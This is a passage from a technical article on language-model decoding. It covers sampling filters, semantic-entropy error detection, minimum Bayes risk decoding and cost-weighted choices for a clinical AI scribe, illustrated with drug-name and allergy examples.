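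Two mild settings can also combine to remove a word. In the example, a nucleus of 0.95 keeps "hydroxyzine". But if the system first applies a temperature of 0.7, the combined probability of the three likelier words rises to 0.977, and the same nucleus removes "hydroxyzine". If the system filters first, the word stays in, with a probability of 0.02. The popular program llama.cpp filters first by default, while La Rosa applied temperature first in most tests. Reversing the order changed accuracy by at most four points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, so an ordinary benchmark would barely show the difference.

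### The dispute over min-p

Researchers disagree about whether min-p is better than the older filters. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reported large gains from min-p at high temperatures. The table shows the share of school mathematics problems that the language model Mistral 7B solved.

| Temperature | No filter | Nucleus | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.6% | 36.1% | 35.2% |
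| 1.0 | 17.5% | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 18.4% |

They also asked people to rate stories and concluded that readers preferred those generated with min-p. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, selected the paper for one of its few oral presentations in 2025.

*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) challenged almost all of this. The original paper had left out the ratings for sampling without a filter. In the critics' tests on the mathematics problems, the filters performed about equally well when each was tuned over the same number of settings. The critics could not substantiate a claim that software projects using min-p had 1.1 million endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the original researchers withdrew it. The critics acknowledged that min-p may help somewhat at high temperatures, where every method gives worse results.

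Nguyen and colleagues have since added the missing ratings but still conclude that min-p is better. In their revised table, at a temperature of 1 and the looser filter settings, story quality is 8.02 out of 10 with min-p and 7.96 with no filter, a difference well within the margin of error. They also ran a second study with readers. They interpret its results as support for their conclusion, while their critics interpret them as further evidence against it.

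According to *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy* (Schaeffer, 2026), which gives one side's account, conferences later rejected the critique more than once, and one referred it for an ethics review. Schaeffer raises the same objections, especially unequal tuning, against a newer filter called p-less sampling.

La Rosa's experiment answers much of the practical question. It compared four filters with plain sampling on school mathematics and multiple-choice exam questions, using open models of up to 12 billion parameters. For the six models whose accuracy held up fairly well as the temperature rose, no filter reliably helped at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0, and the largest gain in 96 comparisons was 3.3 points. Other models broke down at 1.3, mostly by rambling until they reached the length limit. Every filter helped in those cases, once by 21 points. In the original min-p test, Mistral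 7B lost two fifths of its accuracy between 0.7 and 1.0, so the gain at 1.0 in that test fits the same pattern. Each task in La Rosa's experiment had only 50 questions, so the results can't rule out gains of up to nine points at normal temperatures.

*Min-k Sampling* (2026) found that at temperatures of 5 and 10, which few users would choose, accuracy often fell close to zero with top-k, nucleus and even min-p sampling. The paper proposed another filter.

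None of these experiments counted names or negations. Still, if a model keeps its accuracy at a temperature of 1.0 without a filter, a developer who wants to see rare content loses little by switching the filter off. Llama-3.1-8B would be a poor candidate for this because it had already lost eight points on the exam questions by that temperature.

### Drawing many outputs

Content that a single sample is likely to miss may appear if the system draws more. Content with probability $p$ is absent from one sample with probability $1-p$ and from $n$ independent samples with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

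$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Probability of the content | 1 sample | 10 samples | 32 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 30% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 40% | 81% | 99.4% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 28% | 63% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |

The relevant $p$ is the probability after temperature and filtering. In the "takes" example, "hydroxyzine" has a probability of 0.05 and an 81% chance of appearing in 32 samples. A temperature of 0.5 lowers its probability to 0.006 and that chance to 18%. A nucleus of 0.9 lowers both to zero, however many samples are drawn. Users of a commercial model may not know which adjustments the vendor applies, in which case they cannot tell whether a missing word had a very low probability or was removed by a filter.

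A wrong drug name with a probability of 0.05 has the same 81% chance of appearing in 32 samples as the correct one, so the system needs a rule for selecting one output. To show how much a good rule could gain, Eikema and Aziz compared 30 samples with the human translation and picked the best match. The average score on the test text rose to 32.0, against 28.6 for beam search and 22.4 for a single sample. For Sinhala and Nepali, five to ten samples were enough to beat beam search, while English and German test text needed 15 to 25. A deployed translator has no human translation to compare against, but it can choose by agreement among the samples, through a majority vote or minimum Bayes risk decoding. However, a name that appears in only two of 32 samples will usually lose a vote.

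For a clinical note, even a perfect selector may have no complete candidate to choose. Suppose a note should contain 20 facts and each has an independent 0.8 chance of appearing in a sample. Every fact will almost certainly appear somewhere among 32 samples, but each sample has only a 1.2% chance of containing all 20, and the chance that at least one of the 32 does is 31%. If none does, a system would have to combine facts from several drafts to recover them all, and it could combine the drafts' errors too.

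### Disagreement as a warning

Several samples can be useful even if the system shows the user only one. If half of them name one drug and half another, a doctor should check. Simply comparing the texts would flag too many harmless rewordings.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore grouped answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. If a share $f_g$ of the samples falls into group $g$, the semantic entropy is

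$$-\sum_g f_g\log f_g$$

Semantic entropy is zero when all the samples agree and rises as they spread over more groups. In one of the paper's examples, the same model was asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. A reader could easily miss the one-letter difference.

The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the score detected wrong answers. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. With ten samples per question, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and task, while an entropy that treated every wording as different averaged 0.691. Grouping answers by meaning therefore accounted for about a third of the improvement over guessing. The grouping can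 go wrong, and in one case it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as conflicting answers.

For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split a biography into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers. This method can expose an invented dose in a clinical note but not a missing allergy, because the questions come only from claims already in the text. *CARE* (2026), which develops safety checks for medical summaries, describes omission detection as comparatively underdeveloped. Comparing complete drafts could help if at least one mentions the allergy.

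Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, tested the method on 706 questions about medical images. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered each question 15 times at a temperature of 1.0, and the system withheld its answer when the entropy was above a threshold. With the stricter of two thresholds, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3%, but it answered only 334 of the questions. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 63.8%, and it answered 499.

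Much of the improvement came from avoiding hard kinds of question. In the larger of the two question sets, filtering raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 59.0% to 79.0%. The filter removed 114 of the 125 questions about abnormalities, which the model rarely got right, but only 11 of the 125 about the type of scan, which it usually got right. This change in the mix of questions alone would have raised accuracy to about 73%. Knowing which questions to refer to a radiologist is valuable, but the method was less good at separating right from wrong answers to the same kind of question.

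The threshold also matters for drug names. The researchers used logarithms to base 10 and set the stricter limit at 0.3, a quarter of the maximum for 15 samples. If nine samples contained "hydralazine" and six contained "hydroxyzine", the entropy would be 0.29, and the system would answer without a warning. Two names can produce an entropy of at most 0.301, so the looser limit of 0.6 would never flag a disagreement between only two drugs. A clinical system would do better to flag any second drug name that appears more than once or twice.

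Running a system repeatedly at temperature 0 cannot replace sampling. Joshi and colleagues explain that such runs can differ because of rounding in the computer's arithmetic, which depends partly on what other requests the server is handling. Rounding can change which of two words ranks first when their probabilities are 0.500 and 0.499, but not when they are 0.65 and 0.30, so a reader of ten identical transcripts could not tell that "hydroxyzine" had a probability of 0.30.

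### Errors that every sample repeats

Comparing samples can't reveal a mistake that they all share, as in the "lorvastin" example. Farquhar and colleagues warn that their method does not help with systematic errors, and *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) lists the same weakness in methods that rely on agreement.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well semantic entropy detects errors on trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 samples all had the same meaning as the model's wrong greedy answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, where 0.5 is chance. The failure follows largely from the definition, since unanimous samples have an entropy of zero. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because correct answers sometimes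 vary between samples, which gives them higher entropy than the unanimous errors.

Larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If this also holds for newer models, checking for disagreement between samples will catch a shrinking share of errors. In the radiology results, for example, GPT-4.1 still answered 31 questions about abnormalities after the stricter filter. Its samples agreed closely, but only 9.7% of its answers were correct.

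Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which may have made some of the errors they counted look more unanimous than they were. If the correct one-word answer has a probability of 0.2 and a wrong one has 0.8, fifteen samples at that temperature will all miss the correct answer 40% of the time, compared with 3.5% at a temperature of 1.0. A developer who wants a warning signal should therefore sample at 1.0 without a filter, even if the text shown to the user is generated at a lower temperature.

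A second model can help detect errors that more samples from the first would not reveal. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues trained a detector on the internal activity of both the answering model and a second model as they processed the answer. For Llama3.1-8B on the science questions, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. The second model is less useful if both models' training data predate the drug, because neither will have learned its name.

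## Minimum Bayes risk decoding

When a system draws 32 drafts of a translation, minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding chooses the one that is most similar, on average, to the model's other likely outputs. This draft may differ from the most probable output and include content that it omits. Whether it does depends mainly on how the system measures similarity.

### The rule and the algorithm

A utility $u(y,h)$ is a score for how good output $h$ is if $y$ is the correct one. The system does not know the correct output, so it averages the score over all the outputs the model could produce, weighted by their probabilities:

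$$h^*=\arg\max_h\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,u(y,h)$$

With a loss in place of the utility, the same rule minimises the expected loss, which statisticians call the Bayes risk. No computer can sum over every possible text, so the usual algorithm works with samples:

1. Draw $N$ outputs from the model. These are the candidates.
2. Draw $S$ outputs at random from the model's own probabilities. They stand in for the unknown correct output, and researchers call them pseudo-references. Many systems simply reuse the candidates.
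3. Compute the utility for every pair of a candidate and a pseudo-reference.
4. Average each candidate's scores over the pseudo-references.
5. Return the candidate with the highest average.

The second step needs plain random samples. Eikema and Aziz (2021), in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, found that using nucleus samples or beam search outputs as pseudo-references biased the averages. The candidates can come from any method, and the best results came from a mixture of random samples, nucleus samples and beam search outputs.

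Minimum Bayes risk decoding predates neural machine translation. Goel and Byrne applied it to speech in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Automatic Speech Recognition* (2000) to reduce word errors rather than maximise the chance of a perfect sentence. Kumar and Byrne applied it to translation in 2004 and described the result as a "consensus" translation. Most systems of that period, and many later ones, took both candidates and pseudo-references from beam search's list of probable outputs, so a word that beam search had pruned could not enter the comparison. In 2020, Eikema and Aziz replaced the list with random samples, which gives a rare word a chance of appearing in proportion to its probability.

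A small number of samples is often enough when the utility separates the candidates clearly. In the food example, outputs with a negation have 70% of the probability. If the system includes the negation only when most samples do, it wrongly omits it about 8% of the time with 11 samples and 1% of the time with 31.

### The cost and how to reduce it

If the same $N$ samples serve as candidates and pseudo-references, the algorithm needs $N^2$ comparisons. With 405 samples, that is 164,025 for one sentence. The simplest way to reduce this is to use fewer pseudo-references than candidates. Comparing 1,005 candidates with 100 pseudo-references takes 100,500 comparisons, and Eikema and Aziz found that this gave better translations than the 405-by-405 version.

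They also tested a two-stage method. It first ranks 405 candidates by their single-word overlap with 50 samples, which is quick to compute. It then compares the best 50 candidates with 100 samples using BEER, a more elaborate translation score. On an English-to-German test, this cut the time for comparisons from 23,156 seconds to 726. Drawing the samples took another 8,066 seconds, so the whole procedure still took about 45 times as long as beam search, which needed 194 seconds. Sampling is easy to spread over several processors, but the method is hardly practical for live interpreting, though it could suit a clinic that translates leaflets overnight.

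The low-compute first stage may discard candidates that contain a "not" or an unusual drug name before the better utility can compare them, because word overlap gives these words little weight. Average quality scores would hardly reveal such losses.

Neural utilities also allow some computation to be reused. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used COMET, a neural network that predicts human ratings of translations. COMET first turns each sentence into a list of numbers and then compares the lists. The first step takes more computation, so they ran it only once per sentence and repeated only the comparison for every pair.

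### Modes and majority votes as special cases

Under exact-match scoring, an output's expected utility is its own probability, so mode-seeking decoding is MBR decoding with the strictest possible utility.

Developers often use majority voting. They have a language model answer a question many times, extract the final answer from each response and return the most common one. Only the extracted answers have to match, not the full responses. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, prove that the most common answer is the best choice when the utility is 1 for the same extracted answer and 0 for a different one. The expected loss is then $1-\max_k p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of samples with answer $k$. If a system extracted only "with food" or "without food" from each translation in the food example, "without food" would win by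 0.70 to 0.30.

Voting changes little when an answer has only one common wording. Tomov and colleagues found that the language model Gemma 3 12B got 41.6% of trivia questions wrong when voting over 20 samples per question, compared with 41.7% using beam search.

MBR decoding can also do little to help when the mode has more than half the probability, because Schlüter and colleagues' theorem then applies to any distance-like loss.

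### The food example under different utilities

Word-overlap F1 is a simple similarity score. It is twice the number of shared words, divided by the total number of words in the two texts. "Take it with food" and "do not take it with food" share four words and have ten in total, so their F1 is 0.8. The expected F1 of "take it with food" is

$$0.30(1)+0.25(0.800)+0.20(0.889)+0.15(0.727)+0.10(0.667)\approx0.854$$

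The table gives the expected utility of all five outputs under F1, recall and negation match. Recall is the share of the pseudo-reference's words that the candidate contains. Negation match is 1 if both texts have a negation or both lack one, and 0 otherwise.

| Candidate | F1 | Recall | Negation match |
|---|---|---|---|
| take it with food | **0.854** | 0.772 | 0.30 |
| never take it with food | 0.808 | 0.812 | **0.70** |
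| do not take it with food | 0.805 | 0.877 | **0.70** |
| you must not take it with food | 0.744 | **0.878** | **0.70** |
| avoid taking it with food | 0.631 | 0.634 | **0.70** |

With F1, MBR decoding still selects the dangerous sentence. Its four words occur in nearly all the other outputs, whereas each negated version adds words that most of the others lack. MBR decoding is good at rejecting an output that is unlike the rest, such as an empty one, because its F1 with every other text is 0. But an output that has lost only one small word still closely resembles the others, so this strength doesn't help here.

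Recall selects a negated sentence because it favours longer translations, so on another leaflet it could just as easily select a translation with an invented warning.

A utility that depends on the negation corrects the error. The four negated outputs tie at 0.70, and a second score can break the tie. If the system multiplies the negation match by F1, "do not take it with food" wins with 0.565, and the dangerous sentence drops to 0.30. Adding the two scores also works, provided the negation match has a weight of slightly more than a tenth. Even if the check recognised "not" and "never" but missed "avoid", the negation would still win by 0.60 to 0.40.

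None of this helps when the correct content has only a minority of the probability. When the speaker said "hydroxyzine", the recogniser gave "hydralazine" a probability of 0.65 and the correct name 0.30. A utility that checks only the drug name gives the two outputs those same scores, so the system chooses the wrong drug however carefully it compares names. Changing that result requires unequal penalties for the two mistakes.

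MBR decoding can even lose minority content that the mode keeps. In the earlier example, the mode kept the correct name, which had a probability of 0.40, because two wrong names split the rest, 0.35 to 0.25. But if the wrong names have a similarity of 0.6 to each other and only 0.3 to the correct one, the correct name's expected utility is $0.40+0.60(0.3)=0.58$. The first wrong name's is $0.35+0.25(0.6)+0.40(0.3)=0.62$, so MBR decoding selects it.

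### Average quality in translation

In their 2020 experiments, Eikema and Aziz used 30 random samples as both candidates and pseudo-references, with METEOR as the utility. The table gives METEOR scores on the test text.

| Direction | Beam search | MBR |
|---|---|---|
| English to Nepali | 31.3 | 34.9 |
| English to Sinhala | 30.3 | 34.8 |
| Nepali to English | 17.2 | 16.6 |
| Sinhala to English | 18.4 | 17.7 |
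| English to German | 34.9 | 31.5 |
| German to English | 39.4 | 37.3 |

For Nepali and Sinhala, which had little training data, MBR decoding had an average score of 26.0 and beam search 24.3. The whole advantage came from translation out of English. For German, with 5.9 million training pairs, MBR decoding averaged 34.4 and beam search 37.1. The comparison favours MBR decoding somewhat, because the same metric was used as its utility and to evaluate the translations.

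In the 2021 experiments, quality rose steadily as Eikema and Aziz increased the number of samples from 30 to 405, so they found no equivalent of the beam search curse. In English to German translation, MBR decoding with the two-stage method and the mixed candidates beat beam search by 0.4 points on BEER, the metric it was optimising, but lost by 0.4 points on BLEU.

The case for MBR decoding strengthened when researchers switched to neural utilities. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag and colleagues (2022) used BLEURT, another network trained on human ratings. People preferred the resulting translations to beam search outputs, even though the translation model gave them considerably lower probabilities. Readers' preferences between translations of a news story are good evidence about overall quality, but much weaker evidence about how often a digit is wrong.

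Müller and Sennrich trained translation systems on data in which some of the translations were copies of the source sentence. When about 10% of the training examples were copies, around half of beam search's outputs were copies, while fewer than 10% of MBR decoding's outputs were. They also trained a German-to-English system on medical text and tested it on four other kinds of text. MBR decoding produced fewer translations unrelated to the source, and it scored better overall on two of the four. Copies and unrelated sentences look nothing like the other samples, so a rule that favors consensus rejects them easily.

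Their result for rare words was less encouraging. Random samples contained rare words about as often as they should, but MBR decoding chose outputs with too few of them, though the shortage was smaller than with beam search. Müller and Sennrich explain that a rare word appears in few samples, so a candidate that contains it shares fewer words with the others and gets a lower average score.

### Wrong numbers and names

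Amrhein and Sennrich provide the most direct evidence on crucial content. They trained standard translation systems between German and English, drew 100 random samples for each of about 1,000 news sentences per direction, and applied MBR decoding with several utilities. These included chrF++, which measures overlap as BLEU does but mainly in short strings of letters, and two versions of COMET, from 2020 and 2021.

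A program then compared the numbers in each translation with those in the source, and people's names with those in a human translation. The table shows the F1 scores in percent. For the MBR outputs from the four original utilities, the researchers also checked every number the program had flagged and calculated the real errors as a share of all numbers in both directions combined.

| Decoding | Numbers, German to English | Numbers, English to German | Names, German to English | Names, English to German | Real number errors |
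|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 | not counted |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 | 4.4% |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 | 4.6% |
| MBR with COMET 2020 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 | 7.2% |
| MBR with COMET 2021 | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 | 16.6% |
| MBR with retrained COMET 2020 | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 | not counted |

Beam search did best in every column. Its scores for numbers exceeded those of the human translations (93.2 and 93.5) because the program also counts legitimate changes, such as "15:00" for "3 pm", as errors. These false alarms made up about 3% of all numbers for each utility the researchers checked, so they do not explain the gap between COMET and the other utilities.

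In one example, the German source said that a musician named Green left a band in 1970, but the translation chosen with COMET as the utility said 1980. Amrhein and Sennrich report that in several such cases most of the samples had the correct number. The correct number therefore had a majority of the probability, and a majority vote on the number alone would have kept it, but choosing a whole sentence by consensus lost it.

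To find out why, they took a human translation, changed one detail at a time and measured how far its average COMET score against the same 100 samples fell. From German to English, replacing one digit of a number lowered the score by 0.024. Replacing one letter in an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.270, about eleven times as much. Two correct human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average. A candidate with a wrong year can therefore be chosen if its wording is only slightly closer to that of the other samples.

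The poor quality of random samples was only part of the cause. The researchers repeated the test with beam search outputs as candidates and human translations as references, as COMET is meant to be used. All the penalties grew, but replacing a digit still lowered the score by only 0.041, compared with 0.410 for replacing a letter in a noun. BLEU and chrF++, though cruder, were more sensitive to changes in numbers and names than in other nouns.

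The obvious fix is to retrain COMET to penalise such errors more heavily. Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 training examples with altered numbers and names to the original 640,000 and lowered the altered examples' quality ratings. The largest reduction in ratings worked best. COMET then penalised several kinds of number and name errors more than comparable noun errors, although it still penalised replaced digits too lightly. As the last row of the table shows, the retrained version did better than the original but worse than beam search throughout. On German-to-English numbers, it overtook chrF++ but not BLEU.

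These results combine two separate losses. MBR decoding did worse than beam search even with BLEU and chrF++ as utilities, probably in part because random samples contain more stray errors. The further drop with COMET comes from the utility. A current system with better candidates would have fewer wrong numbers to choose from, so the 2022 error rates don't predict how often it would make mistakes. But if the utility score barely changes when a digit is wrong, MBR decoding could still choose a candidate with the wrong dose.

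The experiment did not measure negation. The researchers mention finding some polarity errors, in which a translation reverses a statement's meaning, but did not count them.

### Biases from the utility

The chosen outputs take on whatever the utility favours, which affects their length as well as their numbers. In Müller and Sennrich's Danish-to-Esperanto test, human translations averaged 11.9 tokens. MBR translations averaged 10.6 tokens with a version of chrF that stresses precision (the share of the candidate's content that the reference supports) and 12.5 with a version that stresses recall.

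Precision is an especially bad choice of utility when a short output can leave out crucial content. In the food example, nearly every word of "take it with food" appears in the other outputs, so its expected precision is 0.975, compared with 0.82 for "Never take it with food".

Many utilities give a different score when the candidate and the reference trade places. To address this, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, combine the scores from both directions with terms for how well each candidate and each pseudo-reference scores overall, and put an adjustable weight on each of the four parts. They tried 6,561 combinations of weights on 12 translation tests. The best weights for one English-to-German test raised chrF on the following year's test from 50.05 to 50.18, a very small gain in an average score, and the study did not count names, numbers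 or negations. More usefully, they found that the effect of the weights depended mainly on the utility and much less on the task, so a developer could probably reuse settings found on one kind of text on another.

Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, measured how far gains in the utility score carry over to other scores. They drew 256 candidates per sentence from a small English-to-German model. With COMET as the utility, COMET rose by 8.0 points and BLEU fell by 0.5. With BLEURT, BLEURT rose by 7.4 points and BLEU fell by 1.4. Some of the improvement was probably real, since the COMET utility also raised BLEURT by 3.3 points and a third neural score by 4.9. BLEU penalises good rewordings, so a small drop in BLEU does not prove that the translations got worse. But neural scores may be insensitive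 to the same errors, such as a wrong digit, and agreement among them would not reveal those errors.

To reduce this overfitting, Soetedjo and colleagues arranged the scores in a table of candidates by pseudo-references. They rebuilt the table from only its strongest one to three patterns, then chose the winner from the rebuilt scores. With two patterns and BLEURT as the utility, the average across the other metrics improved by 0.12 standard deviations, but it worsened by the same amount with BLEU as the utility.

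All of the tests used average quality scores. The method might even be harmful for crucial content, because it treats small irregularities in the scores as noise. A wrong digit changes a COMET score so little that the method could smooth the difference away.

### Combining several drafts

A consensus rule that picks one of the drafts returns an incomplete answer if every draft is missing something. Tomov and colleagues avoid this limit by converting each draft into a structure, such as a set of facts, and building a new answer from the structures.

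Suppose the loss is the number of facts wrongly included plus the number wrongly left out. If a fact has probability $p$ of belonging in the answer, including it adds $1-p$ to the expected loss and omitting it adds $p$. The best answer therefore contains every fact whose probability is at least one half. In practice, the system keeps a fact if at least half of the samples contain it.

This works well for content that each draft is likely to include. In the earlier example of a note with 20 facts, each with an independent 0.8 chance of appearing in a draft, there was a 31% chance that at least one of 32 drafts was complete. The combined note would have a more than 99.9% chance of containing all 20 facts. This method also takes less computation, because it counts facts in one pass through the drafts instead of comparing pairs of drafts.

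The same rule consistently removes minority content. If 40% of the drafts mention a penicillin allergy, the combined note never does, whereas a single random draft would mention it 40% of the time. Tomov and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked which oceans border the United States and responds "Pacific", "Atlantic" and "Indian" in three separate samples. No ocean has a majority, so the combined answer is empty. They regard an empty answer as a useful way to abstain. But a doctor could take an empty allergy list in a clinical note to mean that the patient has no allergies, so the system would have to mark the list as uncertain.

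The study tested the method on summaries of news articles with four language models, using 20 samples each. A program extracted relations from every summary, for example that Paris is the capital of France, and compared them with the relations in a reference summary. For all four models, the combined answers had the lowest total of wrong and missing relations, but they never had the highest F1, which gives more weight to finding the correct relations. This would happen if the majority rule removed many doubtful relations, including some correct ones, but the study does not report omissions separately.

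Of the recent MBR decoding studies covered here, this one comes closest to measuring crucial content because it scores individual facts. However, it gives every relation the same weight, whether it is the article's central claim or its least important detail.

### Errors that more samples do not remove

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, proved a limit on how much worse the chosen output can be than the best one. They measure quality by the average utility against what people would write. With $n$ samples, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the shortfall is at most

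$$\frac{3\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}}+\frac{36\sqrt{d\log d}}{n}+2W$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the vector that the utility uses to represent a text, and $W$ measures the distance between the model's distribution and that of human writers. For large $n$, the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. More samples do not reduce the last term. A further result adds another permanent term if the utility differs from the quality that people care about.

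The formula is a poor guide to choosing a sample size. Utilities in the proof range from 0 to 1, so a limit above 1 is uninformative. With $d=768$, a common size, the middle term alone exceeds 1 until $n$ reaches about 2,600. The proof also assumes a simple form of utility that excludes COMET. The formula is useful because it separates the sources of error. For example, $W$ includes the error from a drug name that the model has never learned.

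Using several models is one way to reduce model error. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) observe in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* that limited training data leave many parameter settings almost equally plausible. They draw outputs from models with different plausible settings, pool the outputs and choose the consensus. The models can be small random variations of one trained model or come from separate training runs.

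On English-to-German translation with a fine-tuned Gemma 2B language model, BLEU rose from 19.7 with one model to 20.9 with four variations and 21.2 with four separate runs, using the same number of comparisons in each case. Results on false statements in summaries were less consistent. An automatic checker scored ordinary training with one model at 27.5. Three of the four pooled methods did no better, and the fourth reached 32.9. These are automatic scores averaged over whole test sets, and Daheim and colleagues did not test names, doses or negations separately.

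Pooling could bring a missing name into the comparison without making it win. Suppose one of three recognisers has learned the new drug "lorvastin" and gives it a probability of 0.9, while the other two write "lovastatin" almost every time. The correct name makes up about 30% of the pooled samples and still loses. But a user who sees the samples, or a program that lists every drug name in them, would find a disagreement that neither of the other two recognisers could have shown alone.

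Daheim and colleagues also used expected utility to decide when a system should decline to answer. If the samples differ greatly, even the best candidate has low expected utility, and the system can pass the sentence to a person. On a German-to-English test, this identified the weaker translations well when the candidates were random samples, but failed when they came from beam search on a single model.

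Whether the signal reveals a wrong drug name also depends on the utility. Suppose a doctor dictates a ten-word sentence, the possible transcripts differ only in the drug name, and the wrong name, "hydralazine", has probability 0.65. Any two transcripts with different names have a word-overlap F1 of 0.9, so the wrong transcript's expected utility is $0.65+0.35(0.9)=0.965$. A system that declined only below 0.9 would accept it without a warning. If the utility compared only the drug names, the expected utility would be 0.65, and the same system would send the sentence to the doctor.

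## Weighting errors by the harm they do

A consensus among samples removes content that fewer than half of them contain, even if losing it would do far more harm than wrongly including it. A system can account for this difference by weighting each kind of error by the harm it does and choosing the output with the lowest expected harm. Minimum Bayes risk decoding makes the same calculation, but usually with a similarity score that treats all errors of the same size alike.

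### A threshold for recording an allergy

Suppose an AI scribe is drafting a note from a poor recording, and there is a probability $p$ that the patient mentioned a penicillin allergy. We give each outcome an invented harm score, with 0 for a correct note. Leaving out a real allergy scores 50, because another doctor might prescribe the drug. Recording an allergy that the patient never mentioned scores 5, because the next doctor may choose a less suitable antibiotic. Asking the clinician scores 2 for the time and attention it takes, and it settles whether the patient mentioned the allergy.

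| Action | Expected cost | Expected cost at $p=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the allergy out | $50p$ | 10 |
| Record it | $5(1-p)$ | 4 |
| Ask the clinician | 2 | 2 |

If the scribe cannot ask, it should record the allergy when $5(1-p)<50p$, that is, when $p$ exceeds 5/55, or 1/11. In general, the threshold is the harm of a false entry divided by the sum of the harms of the two errors. If both errors do equal harm, the threshold is one half, which is a majority vote.

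Asking does less expected harm than leaving the allergy out when $p$ is above 0.04, and less than recording it when $p$ is below 0.6, so a scribe that can ask should do so between those values. If it estimates $p$ as the share of 32 samples that mention the allergy, it would ask when 2 to 19 of them do. An allergy with a probability of 0.1 would still appear in fewer than two samples 16% of the time, so low thresholds require more samples.

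In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) set out this rule for classifiers in general and pointed out that acting on the less probable possibility can be best. A bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. At $p=0.2$, a scribe that can't ask should likewise record an allergy that the patient probably did not mention.

Asking can help even when all errors are equally bad. The recogniser in the earlier example gave "hydralazine" a probability of 0.65 and "hydroxyzine" 0.30. If any wrong name carries a loss of 10, writing "hydralazine" has an expected loss of 3.5, so asking is worthwhile if its loss is 2. But in the allergy example, the better of the other two actions never has an expected loss above 4.5, so asking would never be worthwhile if its loss were 5.

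The new drug "lorvastin" has a probability of 0.0001, so asking about it would be worthwhile only if the penalty for missing the name were more than 20,000. If every drug had a penalty that high, the scribe would also ask about many names that nobody had said.

### Who sets the costs

Multiplying all the harm weights by the same number changes no decision, so clinicians only have to judge ratios, such as how many false allergies are as bad as one missed allergy. Rough estimates are often enough. If a missed allergy had a weight of 25 or 100 instead of 50, the scribe should still ask at $p=0.2$. The lowest probability at which it should ask would change to 0.08 or 0.02, respectively, so the exact weight matters mainly for improbable allergies.

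Developers can easily assign costs that contradict one another. Elkan gives the example of a widely used dataset on bank loans, in which the cost was 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for correct decisions. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost. The dataset's costs mixed real losses with missed profits. A developer would make a similar mistake by counting the time spent reading a false allergy but not the time spent reading a true one, which takes just as long.

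The harm an error does also depends on the patient. Wrongly recording an aspirin allergy is a nuisance in most notes but dangerous in a consultation about chest pain, like the one in the audit by Fox and colleagues. A single low threshold for recording every allergy would make this error more common.

The harm from asking a question is probably the hardest to estimate, because it rises with the number of questions. Suppose a tired clinician answers carelessly and misses a real allergy one time in five. At $p=0.2$, the expected harm from asking is then $2+0.2\times0.2\times50=4$, the same as from recording the allergy without asking. Combining questions can reduce the harm. If 30 drugs each have a 0.05 chance of being an allergy, 30 separate questions do a total harm of 60, while a single question about all allergies might resolve them with a harm of 2.

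Asking about one detail also wastes less work than rejecting the whole text. *CARE* compared withholding doubtful medical summaries with marking doubtful sentences, under the same limit on the risk of missing an unsupported statement. Withholding rejected 28% to 84% of summaries, depending on the rule and the type of document, while marking kept every summary and flagged 8% to 24% of sentences. For systems that do reject whole outputs, Daheim and colleagues found that the average expected utility of all the samples was a slightly better signal for when to reject than the expected utility of the chosen output alone.

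### When the probabilities are wrong

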